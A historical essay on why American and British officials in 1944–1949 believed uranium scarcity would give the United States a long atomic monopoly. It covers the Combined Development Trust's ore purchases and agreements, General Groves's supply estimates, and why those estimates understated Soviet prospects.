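# The uranium scarcity premise behind expectations of a long US atomic monopoly

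## Why uranium ore seemed to decide who could build an atomic bomb

From the summer of 1945 until August 1949, the United States was the only country that had atomic bombs. Many American and British officials expected this to last, partly because they believed usable uranium ore was so rare, and so fully in Western hands, that the Soviet Union could not build a bomb for many years. Washington and London had acted on this scarcity premise in June 1944, when they set up the Combined Development Trust to survey, buy and try to control uranium and thorium. The Soviet Union still tested its first bomb on 29 August 1949, after drawing on very poor ore at home, uranium oxide captured in Germany, and mines in East Germany and Czechoslovakia. Today's export controls on AI chips rest on a related hope that a government can slow a rival by cutting off one input the rival cannot easily replace.

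The officials had real grounds for their belief, in physics and in what geologists then knew. Explaining both starts with how uranium ore is turned into material for a bomb.

### From rock to bomb

Uranium ore usually contains a great deal of other rock. The ore grade is the percentage of uranium in the mined rock by weight, though in the 1940s buyers commonly quoted the percentage of uranium oxide instead. A mill crushes the ore, dissolves the uranium out of it and sells uranium oxide (U3O8, or black oxide), the compound in which traders bought and counted uranium. The oxide is about 85 per cent uranium by weight.

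Contractors for the Manhattan Project, the wartime American programme that built the first bombs, then refined the oxide by dissolving it in nitric acid and converting the solution into very pure uranium dioxide. The oxide had to be pure because traces of some elements, such as boron, absorb the neutrons that sustain a chain reaction. By July 1942 one contractor, Mallinckrodt in St Louis, was making a ton of purified oxide a day.

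Natural uranium is about 99.3 per cent uranium-238 and only 0.7 per cent uranium-235, the isotope that can sustain a chain reaction. *Atomic Energy for Military Purposes (The Smyth Report)*, the official American account written by the physicist Henry Smyth in 1945, explained that bomb material could be obtained by either concentrating the uranium-235 or making the new element plutonium. When the scientists proposed their full programme, they did not yet know whether either method would work.

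Concentrating the uranium-235 is called enrichment. Uranium-235 and uranium-238 behave almost identically in chemical reactions, so the plants at Oak Ridge, Tennessee, had to separate them by their difference in mass, which is about one per cent. One plant bent beams of uranium ions with magnetic fields. Another pumped uranium hexafluoride gas through porous barriers again and again.

Engineers make plutonium by loading unenriched uranium metal into a reactor. The uranium-235 in the metal splits and releases neutrons. Some of these split more uranium-235 atoms and keep the reaction going, while others are absorbed by uranium-238, which then turns into plutonium-239. The first large production reactor, the B reactor at Hanford in Washington State, began operating in September 1944 with a design power of 250 megawatts, according to *Applications of Nuclear Physics* (2017). Operators removed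 the irradiated rods from the back of the reactor, cooled them in water tanks and sent them for chemical separation. Plutonium is a different element from uranium, so ordinary chemistry can separate the two, though the work requires thick shielding.

A plutonium bomb still depends on the rare isotope uranium-235. A Manhattan Project veteran points out in *Work on the Manhattan Project, Subsequent Events, and Little Known Facts* (2009) that a reactor uses up the uranium-235 in its fuel to make plutonium. A country needs tonnes of natural uranium whether it makes its bomb from plutonium or uranium-235.

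### How many tonnes

The usual figure for the Hiroshima bomb is about 8.3 tonnes of natural uranium, and for the Nagasaki plutonium bomb about 24 tonnes. The Hiroshima figure is better read as a minimum. *The atomic bomb* (2026) puts the bomb's enriched uranium at about 64 kilograms, which was all there was. At an average enrichment of roughly 80 per cent, it contained about 51 kilograms of uranium-235, while 8.3 tonnes of natural uranium contain only about 59 kilograms. The Oak Ridge plants would have had to recover some 87 per cent of the uranium-235 fed into them, and they recovered far less. The bomb would have needed about 14 tonnes of natural uranium if they recovered half, and about 29 tonnes, more than the Nagasaki bomb, if they recovered a quarter.

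The 24 tonnes of uranium for Nagasaki yielded about 6 kilograms of plutonium in the Hanford reactors, or 250 grams a tonne. That yield depends on how long the uranium stays in the reactor. *Applications of Nuclear Physics* gives about six weeks for the B reactor, while other accounts give three to four months. A longer stay saves ore by making more plutonium per tonne, but it also builds up plutonium-240, an isotope that emits neutrons spontaneously and can make a bomb fizzle. Within limits, a country short of uranium could accept lower-quality plutonium to get more of it from the same ore.

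Starting a reactor is a separate demand for uranium, and the harder one for a newcomer to meet. Below a certain mass of fuel, so many neutrons escape that a chain reaction can't sustain itself, so half a reactor's worth of uranium makes almost no plutonium. The first two Soviet reactors, the experimental F-1 (December 1946) and the production reactor A (1948), together needed roughly 150 tonnes of uranium. That was about six times the amount used to make the Nagasaki bomb's plutonium, and the Soviet Union had to find it before it could produce a useful amount of its own. Once the reactor is running, the demand for new uranium eases. The starting load itself yields plutonium, and at 250 grams of plutonium per tonne, the reactor has used up only about one-twentieth of the uranium-235 in the fuel. A country that builds the right chemical plant can recover the rest.

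The table converts these tonnages into oxide and into ore of two grades, one close to the best ever mined and one very poor. The ore figures leave out uranium lost in milling, so they are too low, especially for the poor ore.

| | Uranium | As oxide | Ore at 65% oxide | Ore at 0.1% oxide |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hiroshima bomb (floor) | 8.3 t | about 10 t | about 15 t | about 10,000 t |
| Nagasaki bomb | 24 t | about 28 t | about 44 t | about 28,000 t |
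| First two Soviet reactors | 150 t | about 177 t | about 270 t | about 177,000 t |

The starting load of uranium also depends on the moderator, the material that slows neutrons down so that uranium-235 catches them more readily. The Americans used graphite at Hanford. Heavy water absorbs fewer neutrons than graphite, so a reactor that uses it can run on much less uranium. *Canadian Contributions to the Manhattan Project and Early Nuclear Research* (Andrews, Andrews and Mason, 2021) describes a small Canadian reactor, ZEEP, which started up in September 1945 with 3.5 tons of uranium metal and 5 tons of heavy water. ZEEP was built to test arrangements of fuel and made a negligible amount of plutonium. The larger NRX reactor was designed to produce 7 grams of plutonium a day, and at that rate it would take more than two years to make enough for one Nagasaki bomb. A government short of uranium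 could use heavy water to reduce the amount it needed, but heavy water was scarce too. In March 1940 nearly the whole world supply, 185 litres, left Oslo on a single aircraft.

### The deposits that anyone knew about

Around 1940 geologists could name four places with concentrated uranium in large amounts.

Shinkolobwe, in the south of the Belgian Congo, was by far the richest uranium mine. The mining company Union Minière du Haut Katanga had worked it since the First World War. Its best ore was at least 65 per cent uranium oxide, at a time when well under one per cent counted as good elsewhere. Even the 2,000 tonnes or so of waste that the company had thought too poor to process contained up to 20 per cent. By the start of 1947, American refiners had extracted about 3,500 tonnes of oxide from about 27,000 tonnes of African ore, an average of 13 per cent, which was far below the best ore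 but still extraordinary.

Eldorado Gold Mines had been mining pitchblende, a heavy black uranium ore, at Great Bear Lake in northern Canada since the early 1930s. The lake was close to the Arctic Circle, and ships could cross it for only about three months a year. The Colorado Plateau in the American West had carnotite, a yellow mineral thinly spread through sandstone. Companies had mined it for radium and later for vanadium, a metal used in steel. The oldest of the four sources was Joachimsthal (now Jáchymov), in the Czech mountains along the German border, where uranium had been a main product since about 1850. Before the war it produced only 15 to 20 tons of oxide a year.

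The Manhattan Project's purchases followed this map closely. In 1942 the project set out to find about 1,500 tonnes of uranium oxide, and by the end of 1946 it had about 9,100. Of this, 68 per cent came from the Congo, 13 per cent from the Colorado Plateau and 11 per cent from Canada. The rest came from scattered sources, including stocks captured in Europe. To the buyers, the world's uranium must have seemed confined to very few places, most of them under friendly governments.

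But the list was short partly because hardly anyone had looked. Uranium had almost no market before the war. American makers of ceramics and glass used about 140 tonnes of oxide a year as a colouring, and in 1941 it sold for about two dollars a pound. Companies mined uranium ore mainly for its radium, which doctors used against cancer and which occurs at roughly one gram to every three tonnes of uranium. As Andrews and colleagues note, Eldorado built its refinery at Port Hope, Ontario, to extract radium, and uranium oxide was a by-product. Only rich ore was profitable to mine for radium, and two companies could supply the whole trade. When Eldorado began to compete with Union Minière, the price of radium fell from 70 Canadian dollars a milligram in 1930 to 21 in 1937. The two firms then formed a cartel and split the markets. Union Minière shut Shinkolobwe in 1937 because it had about thirty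 years' supply in stock. Eldorado closed its own mine in the summer of 1940 and reopened it only in August 1942, on American orders.

Prospectors had no reason to look for uranium under those conditions. Governments also had no reason to hide their deposits, and Time later reported that even the Soviet Union had described its own in detail before the bomb. The deposits known in 1940 were those where radium had once been profitable to mine. They were a poor guide to ore of half a per cent, or a tenth of a per cent, in countries that nobody had surveyed with a Geiger counter.

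The word "reserves" can mislead because it covers only the uranium that people believe they can recover from known deposits at a stated price and with stated techniques, which is a small part of all the uranium in the ground. Uranium is more common in the earth's crust than silver or mercury. Estimates of reserves can also be wrong. In March 1946 British and American officials feared that Shinkolobwe might run out the following year, but it did not.

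Whether ore is usable also depends on how much a buyer is willing to spend on mining and processing it. A government that wants a bomb will accept ore that a radium company would find too expensive. By the end of 1946 the United States had spent about 28 million dollars on raw uranium materials, less than two per cent of the roughly two billion dollars its bomb programme cost. It could have paid ten times as much for ore and still had a bomb project. Any equally determined country could have done the same, though the labour and machinery would have been a much heavier burden for a poorer one.

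### The argument in five premises

Officials rarely set the whole argument out in one place. Put in order, it runs like this:

1. A bomb needs uranium, and nothing else will do in its place.
2. Usable uranium ore is rare, and experts know where it is.
3. The Western allies can control those places.
4. The Soviet Union has no usable ore of its own and cannot get any elsewhere.
5. Without ore, a Soviet bomb is a decade or more away.

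The firmest part of the scarcity premise was the claim that a bomb needs uranium. In early 1946 a committee advising the US State Department on international control of atomic energy concluded, in what became *The Acheson-Lilienthal Report*, that uranium "is the only natural substance that can maintain a chain reaction." The committee considered fusing light elements, as the sun does, and ruled it out for the foreseeable future. They were too cautious about fusion, since the first hydrogen bomb was exploded in 1952, but that weapon needed a fission bomb to set it off, so uranium was still indispensable. Thorium cannot sustain a chain reaction alone, but a country that starts with a fair amount of uranium can use thorium to breed more explosive material. The committee therefore wanted thorium controlled too, as insurance against leaks of uranium.

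The committee's claim about rarity was weaker than the one the scarcity premise requires. It accepted, as "apparently the view of the authorities", that uranium and thorium occur in high concentrations only under very special geological conditions. But it also said that both elements are fairly abundant around the world and that prospectors would clearly find many more sources. This supports the claim that rich ore is rare, but not the claim that a determined state would find no ore it could use, which the monopoly argument depends on. The committee also drew a different policy conclusion from the geology. It reasoned that if rich deposits are few, an international authority has a limited area to survey and supervise, whereas believers in the scarcity premise took the same fact as a reason to expect a monopoly to last.

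The remaining premises are about politics and time, and physics cannot settle them. The West could control nearly all the rich ore while a rival still had plenty of poor ore. The claim that the Soviet Union "has none" could mean that Soviet geologists had found none, or only that Western analysts had not heard of any. Even if both premises were true in 1945, concluding that the monopoly would last "a decade or more" requires an estimate of how fast a state can find ore and open mines when it is willing to do so whatever the expense.

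A rough calculation shows why a careful person could have expected the monopoly to last a decade. At its pre-war pace, the Joachimsthal mine would have needed nine to twelve years to produce the 177 tonnes of uranium oxide for the first two Soviet reactors. But that was its pace when it supplied potters, glassmakers and radium clinics.

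## What the Combined Development Trust controlled, and what it did not

American and British officials began trying to control the world's uranium a year before the first atomic bomb test. In August 1943 Roosevelt and Churchill signed the *Quebec Agreement*, which joined their bomb projects under a Combined Policy Committee of American, British and Canadian members. On 13 June 1944 that committee created the Combined Development Trust, chaired by Major General Leslie Groves, the army engineer who ran the Manhattan Project. The British trustees were Sir Charles Hambro, who headed Britain's raw materials mission in Washington, and Frank Lee of the Treasury. George Bateman, a deputy minister, represented Canada.

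Between 1944 and the end of 1947, Groves deposited 37.5 million dollars for the Trust in a special account outside the usual audits, so that he could spend it abroad without explaining it. The Nuclear Museum's *Combined Development Trust* (2014) describes this as his personal bank account, used to avoid oversight by Congress. The sum was small for its purpose, but at the roughly 1.63 dollars that Groves's Washington office was paying for each pound of oxide in its ore, it would have bought about 10,000 tonnes, more than the Manhattan Project acquired from all sources.

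The Trust bought ore because the Manhattan Project needed uranium and because Groves wanted to keep it from others, above all the Soviet Union. Buying a material to keep it from a rival as well as to use it is called preclusive buying. Most purchases served both purposes, so it is hard to tell from a contract alone which mattered more.

### Finding out where the ore was

Before buying up the world's uranium, Groves had to find out where it was. The Manhattan District, the army organisation behind the atomic bomb project, ran a secret survey from an office in New York under the name Murray Hill Area. Its staff worked through tens of thousands of documents, mostly in foreign languages, and compiled information on more than fifty countries. The Union Mines Development Corporation had an office down the hall. According to the Nuclear Museum, Union Carbide had formed this subsidiary to buy ore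 inside the United States. Its geologists also mapped deposits on the Colorado Plateau, and the Atomic Energy Commission, the civilian agency that replaced the Manhattan District in 1947, based its own exploration there on their work.

Other geologists went abroad. Phillip Merritt, who headed the district's raw materials section, travelled for several years, usually in civilian clothes. In the Congo he looked for deposits other than Shinkolobwe and found none, but he recognised the value of the mine's waste heaps. Waste was also valuable in Colorado, where the project obtained about 1,200 tonnes of oxide from vanadium mills, mainly by reprocessing material the mills had discarded.

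The survey relied largely on published documents, and few people had written about ore too poor to mine for radium, so it had much the same gaps as the pre-war list of deposits. According to Physics Today's *The secret search for uranium in Cold War Morocco*, geologists at the time believed that uranium was rare and occurred mainly in a few rich places. The surveyors also worked from this assumption.

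Officials used the word "control" for three different things: a contract to buy a mine's output, political rights such as a foreign government's promise not to sell without permission, and keeping a rival from getting the ore. The third could happen without a contract or a promise if the ore's owner refused to sell to the rival. Several countries were under control in one of these senses but not in the others.

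### Buying the Congo's output

The Trust got closest to all three kinds of control in the Belgian Congo. The Americans had already bought Union Minière's stored ore, but the Shinkolobwe mine had flooded after it closed in 1937. In the autumn of 1943 Groves tried to have it reopened. Edgar Sengier, the company's director, told him the mine could yield another 9,100 tonnes of ore containing 50 to 60 per cent oxide, but pumping out the water, installing new equipment and hiring workers would take 18 to 20 months. The repairs and pumping cost about 350,000 dollars, and diverting electricity from the copper mines cost another 200,000. Britain led the negotiations because British shareholders owned 30 per cent of the company and the Belgian government was in exile in London.

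The Belgian foreign minister set out the terms in a letter to the American ambassador in London on 26 September 1944 (Spaak, 1944, *The Belgian Minister for Foreign Affairs (Spaak) to the American Ambassador*). The Trust would buy ore containing about 3.44 million pounds (1,560 tonnes) of uranium oxide. That is about 1,330 tonnes of uranium, enough to produce the plutonium for 55 bombs of the Nagasaki type and almost nine times what the first two Soviet reactors needed.

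Belgium also gave the two governments first refusal on all uranium and thorium ore from the Congo until the contract was complete and for ten years afterward. This did not give them ownership of the mine, and it kept the ore from other buyers only as long as Washington and London were willing to buy it. Belgium could keep reasonable quantities for research and industry, but it needed American and British agreement to use the ore for energy. In return, the two governments promised Belgium a fair share in any commercial use they made of the ore for energy.

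The sellers could bargain too. African Metals, which sold the ore for Union Minière, insisted on a gold clause to protect the price if a currency lost value. American law did not allow Groves's negotiators to accept one, so the British accepted the clause on their share of the cost and the Americans paid a 15 per cent premium on theirs.

The purchases brought in ore containing 770 tonnes of oxide between Japan's surrender and the end of March 1946, and about 1,790 tonnes over the next three months, with the mine's new machinery running. The United States and Britain had not agreed how to divide it. During the war all of the ore went to the United States for weapons, and the British members of the Combined Policy Committee pointed out, in minutes that the State Department later published, that this left their country with no reserve. The committee decided that the Trust would hold any surplus.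 The two countries began splitting new deliveries equally only in March 1946, and Britain's share was enough for its own bomb programme.

In December 1945, Groves told the Combined Policy Committee that the Trust's policy was to extract rich deposits as early as possible, and that he hoped the Congo's ore would be exhausted in ten years, according to the State Department's *Minutes of a Meeting of the Combined Policy Committee*. A mining company would normally have mined such a rich deposit more slowly. But extracting the ore quickly would keep it from rivals, and Groves had just warned the committee that governments around the world were moving to nationalise uranium. His plan would do much to deny rivals uranium if most of the world's usable supply was in a few rich mines, but little if there was plenty of poorer ore elsewhere.

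The mine lasted longer than he hoped. In 1953 the Congo was still America's largest uranium supplier, with 1,600 tons, according to The Conversation's *How a rich uranium mine thrust the Congo into the centre*.

### Promises from other governments

Elsewhere the Trust mostly obtained promises, though in some places, such as Canada, it did not need one. Canada was already a partner, and its government had secretly bought out Eldorado, the company with the mine at Great Bear Lake. In June 1942 the company's founder, Gilbert LaBine, sold the government his shares, which were only a quarter of the total. He and a banker then spent eighteen months travelling around North America buying more. In January 1944 the minister responsible, C. D. Howe, announced that the government owned the company.

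Australia bargained over its uranium even though it was part of the British Commonwealth. Britain's Chancellor of the Exchequer asked for an option to buy the uranium for a minimum period, however long the war lasted, and offered to pay up to 45,000 Australian pounds of the development costs. Bruce passed the request from London to the Australian prime minister in *Bruce to Curtin* (1944).

Several approaches concerned thorium, which is useless for a bomb without uranium to start with and comes mainly from a heavy sand called monazite.

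Brazil was one of the first governments that Washington approached. The State Department had learned of the Manhattan Project only at the Yalta Conference in early February 1945. On 17 February, in Rio de Janeiro, the Secretary of State, Edward Stettinius, asked President Getúlio Vargas for monazite sand. Major John Vance, one of Groves's officers, accompanied Stettinius, and Groves passed on Vance's report in *Memorandum by the Commanding General, Manhattan Engineer District (Groves)* (1945). Stettinius wanted Brazil to agree not to sell the sand to others without American consent. He was to avoid discussing prices and quantities, and to secure what the Americans and British called "optional control". He told Vargas that the United States wanted the sand for industry and preferred to buy within the hemisphere. Vargas was willing to negotiate, and the two governments signed an agreement on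 10 July 1945.

The agreement with Brazil for monazite, a sand that contains thorium, produced very little. By 1947 a State Department official was complaining that for well over a year Brazil had shown little inclination to carry it out, that American industry had received almost no monazite and that the government had received no thorium. The State Department's *The Acting Secretary of State to the Embassy in Brazil* gave formal notice that Washington would use its option to continue the agreement. The Brazilian foreign minister answered in 1948 with new terms. According to the State Department, Brazil would keep part of its production, process the sand as far as possible before exporting it, and be free to withdraw if the United Nations adopted a plan for atomic control. In 1952 the two sides again failed to sign a thorium contract. The American negotiator reported that the Brazilians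 could not agree among themselves about exporting thorium.

Britain handled the negotiations in India, where the richest monazite sands lay on the coast of Travancore, a princely state under British protection. In December 1945 Groves reported that monazite mining had stopped and exports were under full control, though the negotiations were still going on. Less than two years later, India became independent and Travancore joined it.

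The Dutch agreement was even less secure. The Netherlands signed it in London on 4 August 1945, two days before Hiroshima. Sir John Anderson, who had led the British side in the uranium talks, told the prime minister that he did not want the Dutch to feel afterwards that anyone had concealed essential information from them. The agreement covered monazite in the Netherlands East Indies, but Japan still occupied the islands, and on 17 August Indonesian nationalists declared independence. The State Department later gave notice that the Americans and British would use their option to extend the agreement for three years. It also pressed the Dutch ambassador for the fullest possible information on how much monazite there was, because the two governments still did not know the size of the deposit.

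Sweden mattered more, because it had uranium and the industry to use it. In late July 1945 the American minister in Stockholm, Herschel Johnson, began asking the Swedes to export no uranium without American and British consent. Stig Sahlin, the secretary general of the Swedish foreign ministry, told him that the government could control uranium completely by withholding export licences. Östen Undén, who became foreign minister on 1 August, said that his government was ready to impose control immediately, but he was much less willing to promise anything to the United States and Britain. After reading the written proposal, he remarked that it went "a long way". Johnson wrote in *Memorandum by the Minister in Sweden (Johnson)* (1945) that the two men "danced warily around the subject of Russia" but understood each other perfectly. Johnson said he feared that Sweden's uranium might tempt someone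 to put extreme pressure on it.

Sweden answered with a note on 11 September 1945 and kept control of its uranium. In October the Swedish government's *Kungl. Maj:ts proposition nr 372* (1945) proposed a law ending mine holders' right to any uranium found in their mines. By 1948 Matthews, in *The Ambassador in Sweden (Matthews) to the Under Secretary of State (Lovett)*, believed that the Swedes would honour their 1945 commitments and would also refuse to send the Soviet Union equipment for a bomb. He saw no likelihood that they would sell uranium to the United States, because that would require them to give up their neutrality first. The Trust had bought none of Sweden's output and held only weak rights over it, but it had most of what it wanted because the Soviet Union was not getting the ore either.

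Sweden was also getting closer to producing uranium. The embassy expected a small plant to produce about nine tonnes a year from kolm, a coal-like material in the country's shale, which the Swedes thought would be enough to build one reactor. A larger plant might produce 20 to 35 tonnes a year. According to a message in the State Department papers, a Swedish official told the British that year that his country had solved the problem of extracting uranium from its low-grade shale, "at least in principle".

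Portugal is the clearest case of preclusive buying. Groves told the Combined Policy Committee that the Trust was trying to get complete control of the Portuguese deposits, which were large enough to let a country that held them do extensive experimental work. By that description they were too small to matter much to the American programme, but they were worth buying because another country might use them to start its own.

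### Taking uranium out of Germany

In Germany the Allies could deny uranium to the Soviet Union by force. When German troops overran Belgium in May 1940, some 3,200 tonnes of uranium compounds belonging to Union Minière were still there. The Manhattan Project's intelligence teams, the Alsos mission, followed the advancing armies into Europe to find out how far the Germans had got with a bomb, and also tracked this material. In the autumn of 1944 they recovered about 68 tons in Belgium and 31 tons at Toulouse in France.

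Most of what they found was at Stassfurt, a salt-mining town in central Germany that the Allies had already assigned to the Soviet zone of occupation. In April 1945 a team that included Hambro of the Trust and was led by Colonel John Lansdale, Groves's security chief, reached a plant there and found about 1,100 tons of ore and other uranium material. Many of the barrels had broken open, so the team repacked the material and trucked it west before Soviet troops could take over the area. Less than four months later, Lansdale was in Stockholm helping to draft the proposal that Undén thought far-reaching.

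The amount of uranium in the barrels is uncertain, but the project's accounts suggest an upper limit. The Manhattan Project got 7.3 per cent of its oxide, or about 660 tonnes, from sources outside the Congo, Colorado and Canada, and this figure includes the captured European stocks. If the accounts include all the Stassfurt material, it contained at most that much. Even a third of 660 tonnes would have been enough to fuel the first two Soviet reactors. None of the promises the Trust obtained from Brazil or the Dutch kept a comparable amount of uranium from the Soviet Union.

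The Allies also bombed the Auergesellschaft plant at Oranienburg, north of Berlin, which processed uranium and thorium into metal for the German project. It too was in the future Soviet zone, and Alsos teams could not reach it before Soviet troops. Groves asked for an air attack, and on 15 March 1945 more than 600 American bombers dropped over 1,500 tons of bombs on Oranienburg. Germany was within weeks of defeat, and the main purpose was to stop the Soviet Union from getting a working plant. In his memoirs Groves wrote that a simultaneous attack on Zossen, the German army's headquarters, hid this purpose from both the Russians and the Germans.

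The team at Stassfurt permanently removed the uranium by truck. The raid on Oranienburg destroyed buildings and machinery but could not destroy uranium, and Soviet teams later collected both uranium and German specialists from their zone.

### Groves's letter of 3 December 1945

By the end of 1945 the Trust had a survey, the Congo's output and a collection of agreements of very uneven value. On 3 December Groves summarized the position in a letter to Robert Patterson, the Secretary of War, who chaired the Combined Policy Committee. The letter, *The Chairman of the Combined Development Trust (Groves) to the Chairman* (Groves, 1945), divided the world's uranium into three classes and estimated how much of each was controlled by what he called the Trust group of nations.

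| Class of uranium | When it could be used | Trust nations | Others |
|---|---|---|---|
| Output of countries already producing | At once | 97% | 3%, not named |
| Large deposits of lower grade | Early commercial development | 60% (South Africa) | 40% (Sweden) |
| Large deposits of low grade, if cost is ignored | Ten years or more | 35% (United States and India) | 65% (Soviet Union and Argentina) |

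The 97 per cent that Groves reported to Patterson described uranium output in 1945, though the Nuclear Museum gives it as a share of the world's uranium ore. The United States was then the only large customer and had paid to reopen the biggest mine. The figure did not include ore that nobody had started to mine.

The percentages also fall as the ore gets poorer and more expensive. The Trust nations had nearly everything in production, but only about a third of the large deposits that a government could use if it ignored cost. Groves wrote that Soviet resources were far inferior and that "in all probability" they could not be made available "unless costs of production are completely disregarded". This was reassuring only if Soviet leaders would care more about cost than American leaders, who had just spent two billion dollars on a weapon without asking whether it was economical.

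A share of the world's uranium is also the wrong measure of what a rival needs, because building a bomb takes a certain tonnage. The Soviet Union needed roughly 150 tonnes for its first two reactors. Groves gave no tonnages for any of the three classes, and he did not say how he divided the 65 per cent between the Soviet Union and Argentina, but he put both countries under "large tonnage" deposits. Even if the ore held only 0.1 per cent oxide, a mine would not have to be very large to produce the 177,000 tonnes or so needed for those two reactors.

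Groves did give one absolute number, and it makes the position look less safe. He assumed that the smallest practical working stock for an atomic project was 100 tons of uranium and thorium. The Manhattan Project acquired about 9,100 tonnes of oxide in a little over four years, or about 2,100 tonnes a year. If that was 97 per cent of world output, the other 3 per cent came to about 65 tonnes a year, and anyone who collected all of it would have had 100 tons in about a year and a half. This arithmetic is crude, because much of the American supply came from old stocks and Groves called all his figures rough approximations. Still, the other 3 per cent could have been enough to start a bomb programme.

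"Control" also meant different things for different countries. In his letter, Groves counted South Africa's 60 per cent as the British Empire's, but South Africa governed itself, and its uranium was in gold ore from which nobody had yet recovered it on a large scale. In 1953, eight years after the letter, the United States got only 500 tons from there, considerably less than it had hoped for, according to The Conversation. India was still a British possession when Groves wrote, but it would soon become independent. He also credited the Trust nations with about 65 per cent of the world's thorium, based on India and Brazil. The Brazilian part depended on an agreement less than five months old, which Brazil later ignored.

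Groves wrote that there was "no possibility" of the Trust getting complete commercial and political control of the world's uranium and thorium, and that geologists thought new discoveries were not improbable in China, Manchuria and Portuguese West Africa. Yet when the Combined Policy Committee discussed the letter, he said the Trust's policy was to try to get exclusive control of all deposits and supplies, wherever they were, and asked the members to confirm it. Patterson saw no alternative until there was a wider international arrangement, and the others agreed. The policy and the letter are compatible if the aim was to get as much as possible for as long as possible. Buying the Congo's ore was worthwhile even if the Trust never got everything else, because the American programme needed it. But partial control was a weaker basis for expecting a long monopoly than one might infer from the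 97 per cent figure.

The committee discussed the Soviet and Argentine deposits. According to the minutes, someone pointed out that developing them would take a revolution in extraction technique. When asked about rich ore, Groves answered that there was no evidence of any in the Soviet Union. Neither point settles whether Soviet engineers could extract uranium from poor ore slowly and expensively with the techniques they had.

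Groves wanted the figures kept secret even from Americans who might be tempted to profit from them, so geologists outside the project could not check his estimates. The publisher's description of Jonathan Helmreich's history of the Trust, *Gathering rare ores* (1986), refers to an attempt to monopolise "the free world's supply of uranium and thorium". That fairly describes what the Trust could reach, but it leaves out the territory that the Red Army had occupied by 1945.

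In the printed letter, Groves named the Soviet Union and possibly Sweden as the only countries outside the Trust's area that might soon challenge it. He mentioned neither Czechoslovakia nor Saxony, the part of eastern Germany across the border from the old Joachimsthal mine. He may have discussed those areas in an attached summary of the Trust's current and planned work, which the State Department's editors did not print. Joachimsthal was well known, and even at its pre-war pace it could have produced Groves's minimum working stock of 100 tons in five to seven years. Saxony was in the Soviet zone of occupation, where Soviet geologists could explore and mine without permission from the Trust or anyone else.

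## Why the Soviet Union was thought to lack usable ore

American officials made three claims about Soviet uranium in these years, which listeners often confused. The first was that Russia had no uranium. The second was that it had no rich ore like the Congo's. The third, on which a long monopoly depended, was that the Soviet Union could not get enough uranium for a bomb programme from ore of any quality.

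The claims that the Soviet Union had no uranium, too little uranium, or no rich ore are distinct. A country without rich ore can still fuel its reactors by mining enough poor ore, and a rich vein can be too small to matter. Showing that the Soviet Union had no uranium would have required searching the country. To show that it had too little, an analyst needed estimates of the ore's tonnage and grade, and of what Stalin's government would spend to extract the metal. In 1945 the Americans had at best rough guesses of these figures.

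### From "no uranium" to "no rich ore"

On 23 April 1945, Groves briefed Secretary of War Henry Stimson in a memorandum titled *Atomic Fission Bombs* (Groves, 1945). He wrote that uranium "is not a widespread element in recoverable amounts" and named the Congo, northern Canada and the Colorado Plateau as the only known sources of even moderate size. His section on uranium supply did not mention the Soviet Union or Joachimsthal. Groves gave no price at which ore would count as "recoverable".

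He seems to have believed in the shortage himself. He told Stimson that the project had secured the Congo's ore partly so that the United States would not end the war with every known source on the American continent nearly exhausted. If he had only been exaggerating the shortage to reassure his superiors, he would have had little need to save American ore.

About a month later, the physicist Leo Szilard visited James Byrnes, who was about to become Secretary of State, to warn him about an arms race. In Szilard's later account, Byrnes replied with the strongest form of the claim, that according to Groves there was no uranium in Russia. Szilard was recalling Byrnes's report of what Groves had said, so the account is poor evidence of Groves's own words. Groves may have said that nobody knew of any rich ore there, and Byrnes may have shortened it. But if Szilard remembered correctly, Byrnes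 believed something that prewar Soviet publications had already contradicted.

By December Groves was claiming something weaker, telling the Combined Policy Committee only that there was no evidence of rich Soviet ore.

The lack of evidence for usable Soviet ore meant much less than it would have if geologists had been able to search the country. The Trust's geologists had walked over the ground in the Congo, but their survey of the Soviet Union relied on reading. Groves admitted the difficulty when he testified to the Senate Special Committee on Atomic Energy (1945) on 28 and 29 November. Some countries, he said, "have had a wall around them", and he knew of nobody who had managed to find uranium deposits by flying low over them. He made a point that also applies to the Soviet survey when he explained why inspectors could never guarantee that a country was not building bombs. Reconnaissance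 aircraft can report what they see, he said, but "they can't tell you something isn't there if they don't see it."

In October 1945, according to State Department minutes, Byrnes complained that American representatives could barely get around Romania and Bulgaria, and said that this was considerably more true of Russia. He was talking about whether inspection of atomic plants could work, but the same lack of access left the United States poorly placed to rule out a uranium deposit in Central Asia.

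Published evidence available in libraries at the time showed that the Soviet Union had uranium. The claim that it had no rich ore was a fair summary of what geologists had published, though it reflected the limits of their knowledge more than the country's actual geology.

### What would have made Soviet ore usable

Whether Soviet ore counted as usable depended on how much the Soviet government would spend on it. Groves judged the ore by American standards, and in his letter to Patterson he considered it unlikely that the Soviets would disregard cost completely.

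At the price Groves's office was paying, the oxide for the first two Soviet reactors would have cost about $640,000. If Soviet ore had been a hundred times as expensive to mine and mill, the oxide would have cost about $64 million, around three per cent of what the United States had spent on its own bomb.

The comparison understates the difficulty. The Soviet Union had just lost much of its industry to the German invasion, and drills, lorries and acid sent to uranium mines were unavailable for rebuilding. But a government willing to build reactors for a bomb was unlikely to be deterred by the price of ore.

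Brien McMahon, the senator who chaired the committee, pressed Groves on this in the November hearings. He said cost had never been a factor in making war and recalled an American financial attaché who had predicted peace because Hitler could not afford to fight. Groves replied that money itself did not matter but economic power did, meaning factories, raw materials and labour. He wondered how far other governments would cut their people's rations, or borrow from the United States, to build plants for attacking it. Groves reasonably argued that a bomb would be a heavy burden for a poor country, but McMahon's point was that dictators had accepted such burdens before.

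In another exchange, Senator Bourke Hickenlooper asked whether a country could run atomic plants with slave labour. Groves thought not. He said forced workers were of no value except for plain physical work like shovelling dirt, because in a complicated plant one man could turn a valve and turn it back without anyone noticing. That is a good reason to doubt that a dictatorship could run an enrichment plant by coercion, but nobody in the room seems to have considered what his exception for physical work meant for mines. Mining poor ore takes a great deal of such work. The mill that extracts the oxide needs chemists and careful operators, but most of the extra work that poor ore creates is in moving and crushing rock.

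Opening a mine takes time even if a government ignores the cost. A new mine on poor ore in a remote region would surely take longer than the 18 to 20 months that Sengier had allowed for reopening Shinkolobwe. But Groves's figure of ten years or more was at least six times as long, and he gave no schedule to support it.

### What the twenty years rested on

Groves made his best-known forecast on 29 November 1945, his second day of testimony. He said that a nation working in complete secrecy could catch up and produce a bomb in 15 to 20 years, "more likely the latter," or in five to seven years with a great deal of help from the United States, Britain and Switzerland. He included Switzerland because it made precision machinery. He did not name the country he had in mind, but Senator Tom Connally objected that he had mentioned so many others that anyone could identify it by elimination.

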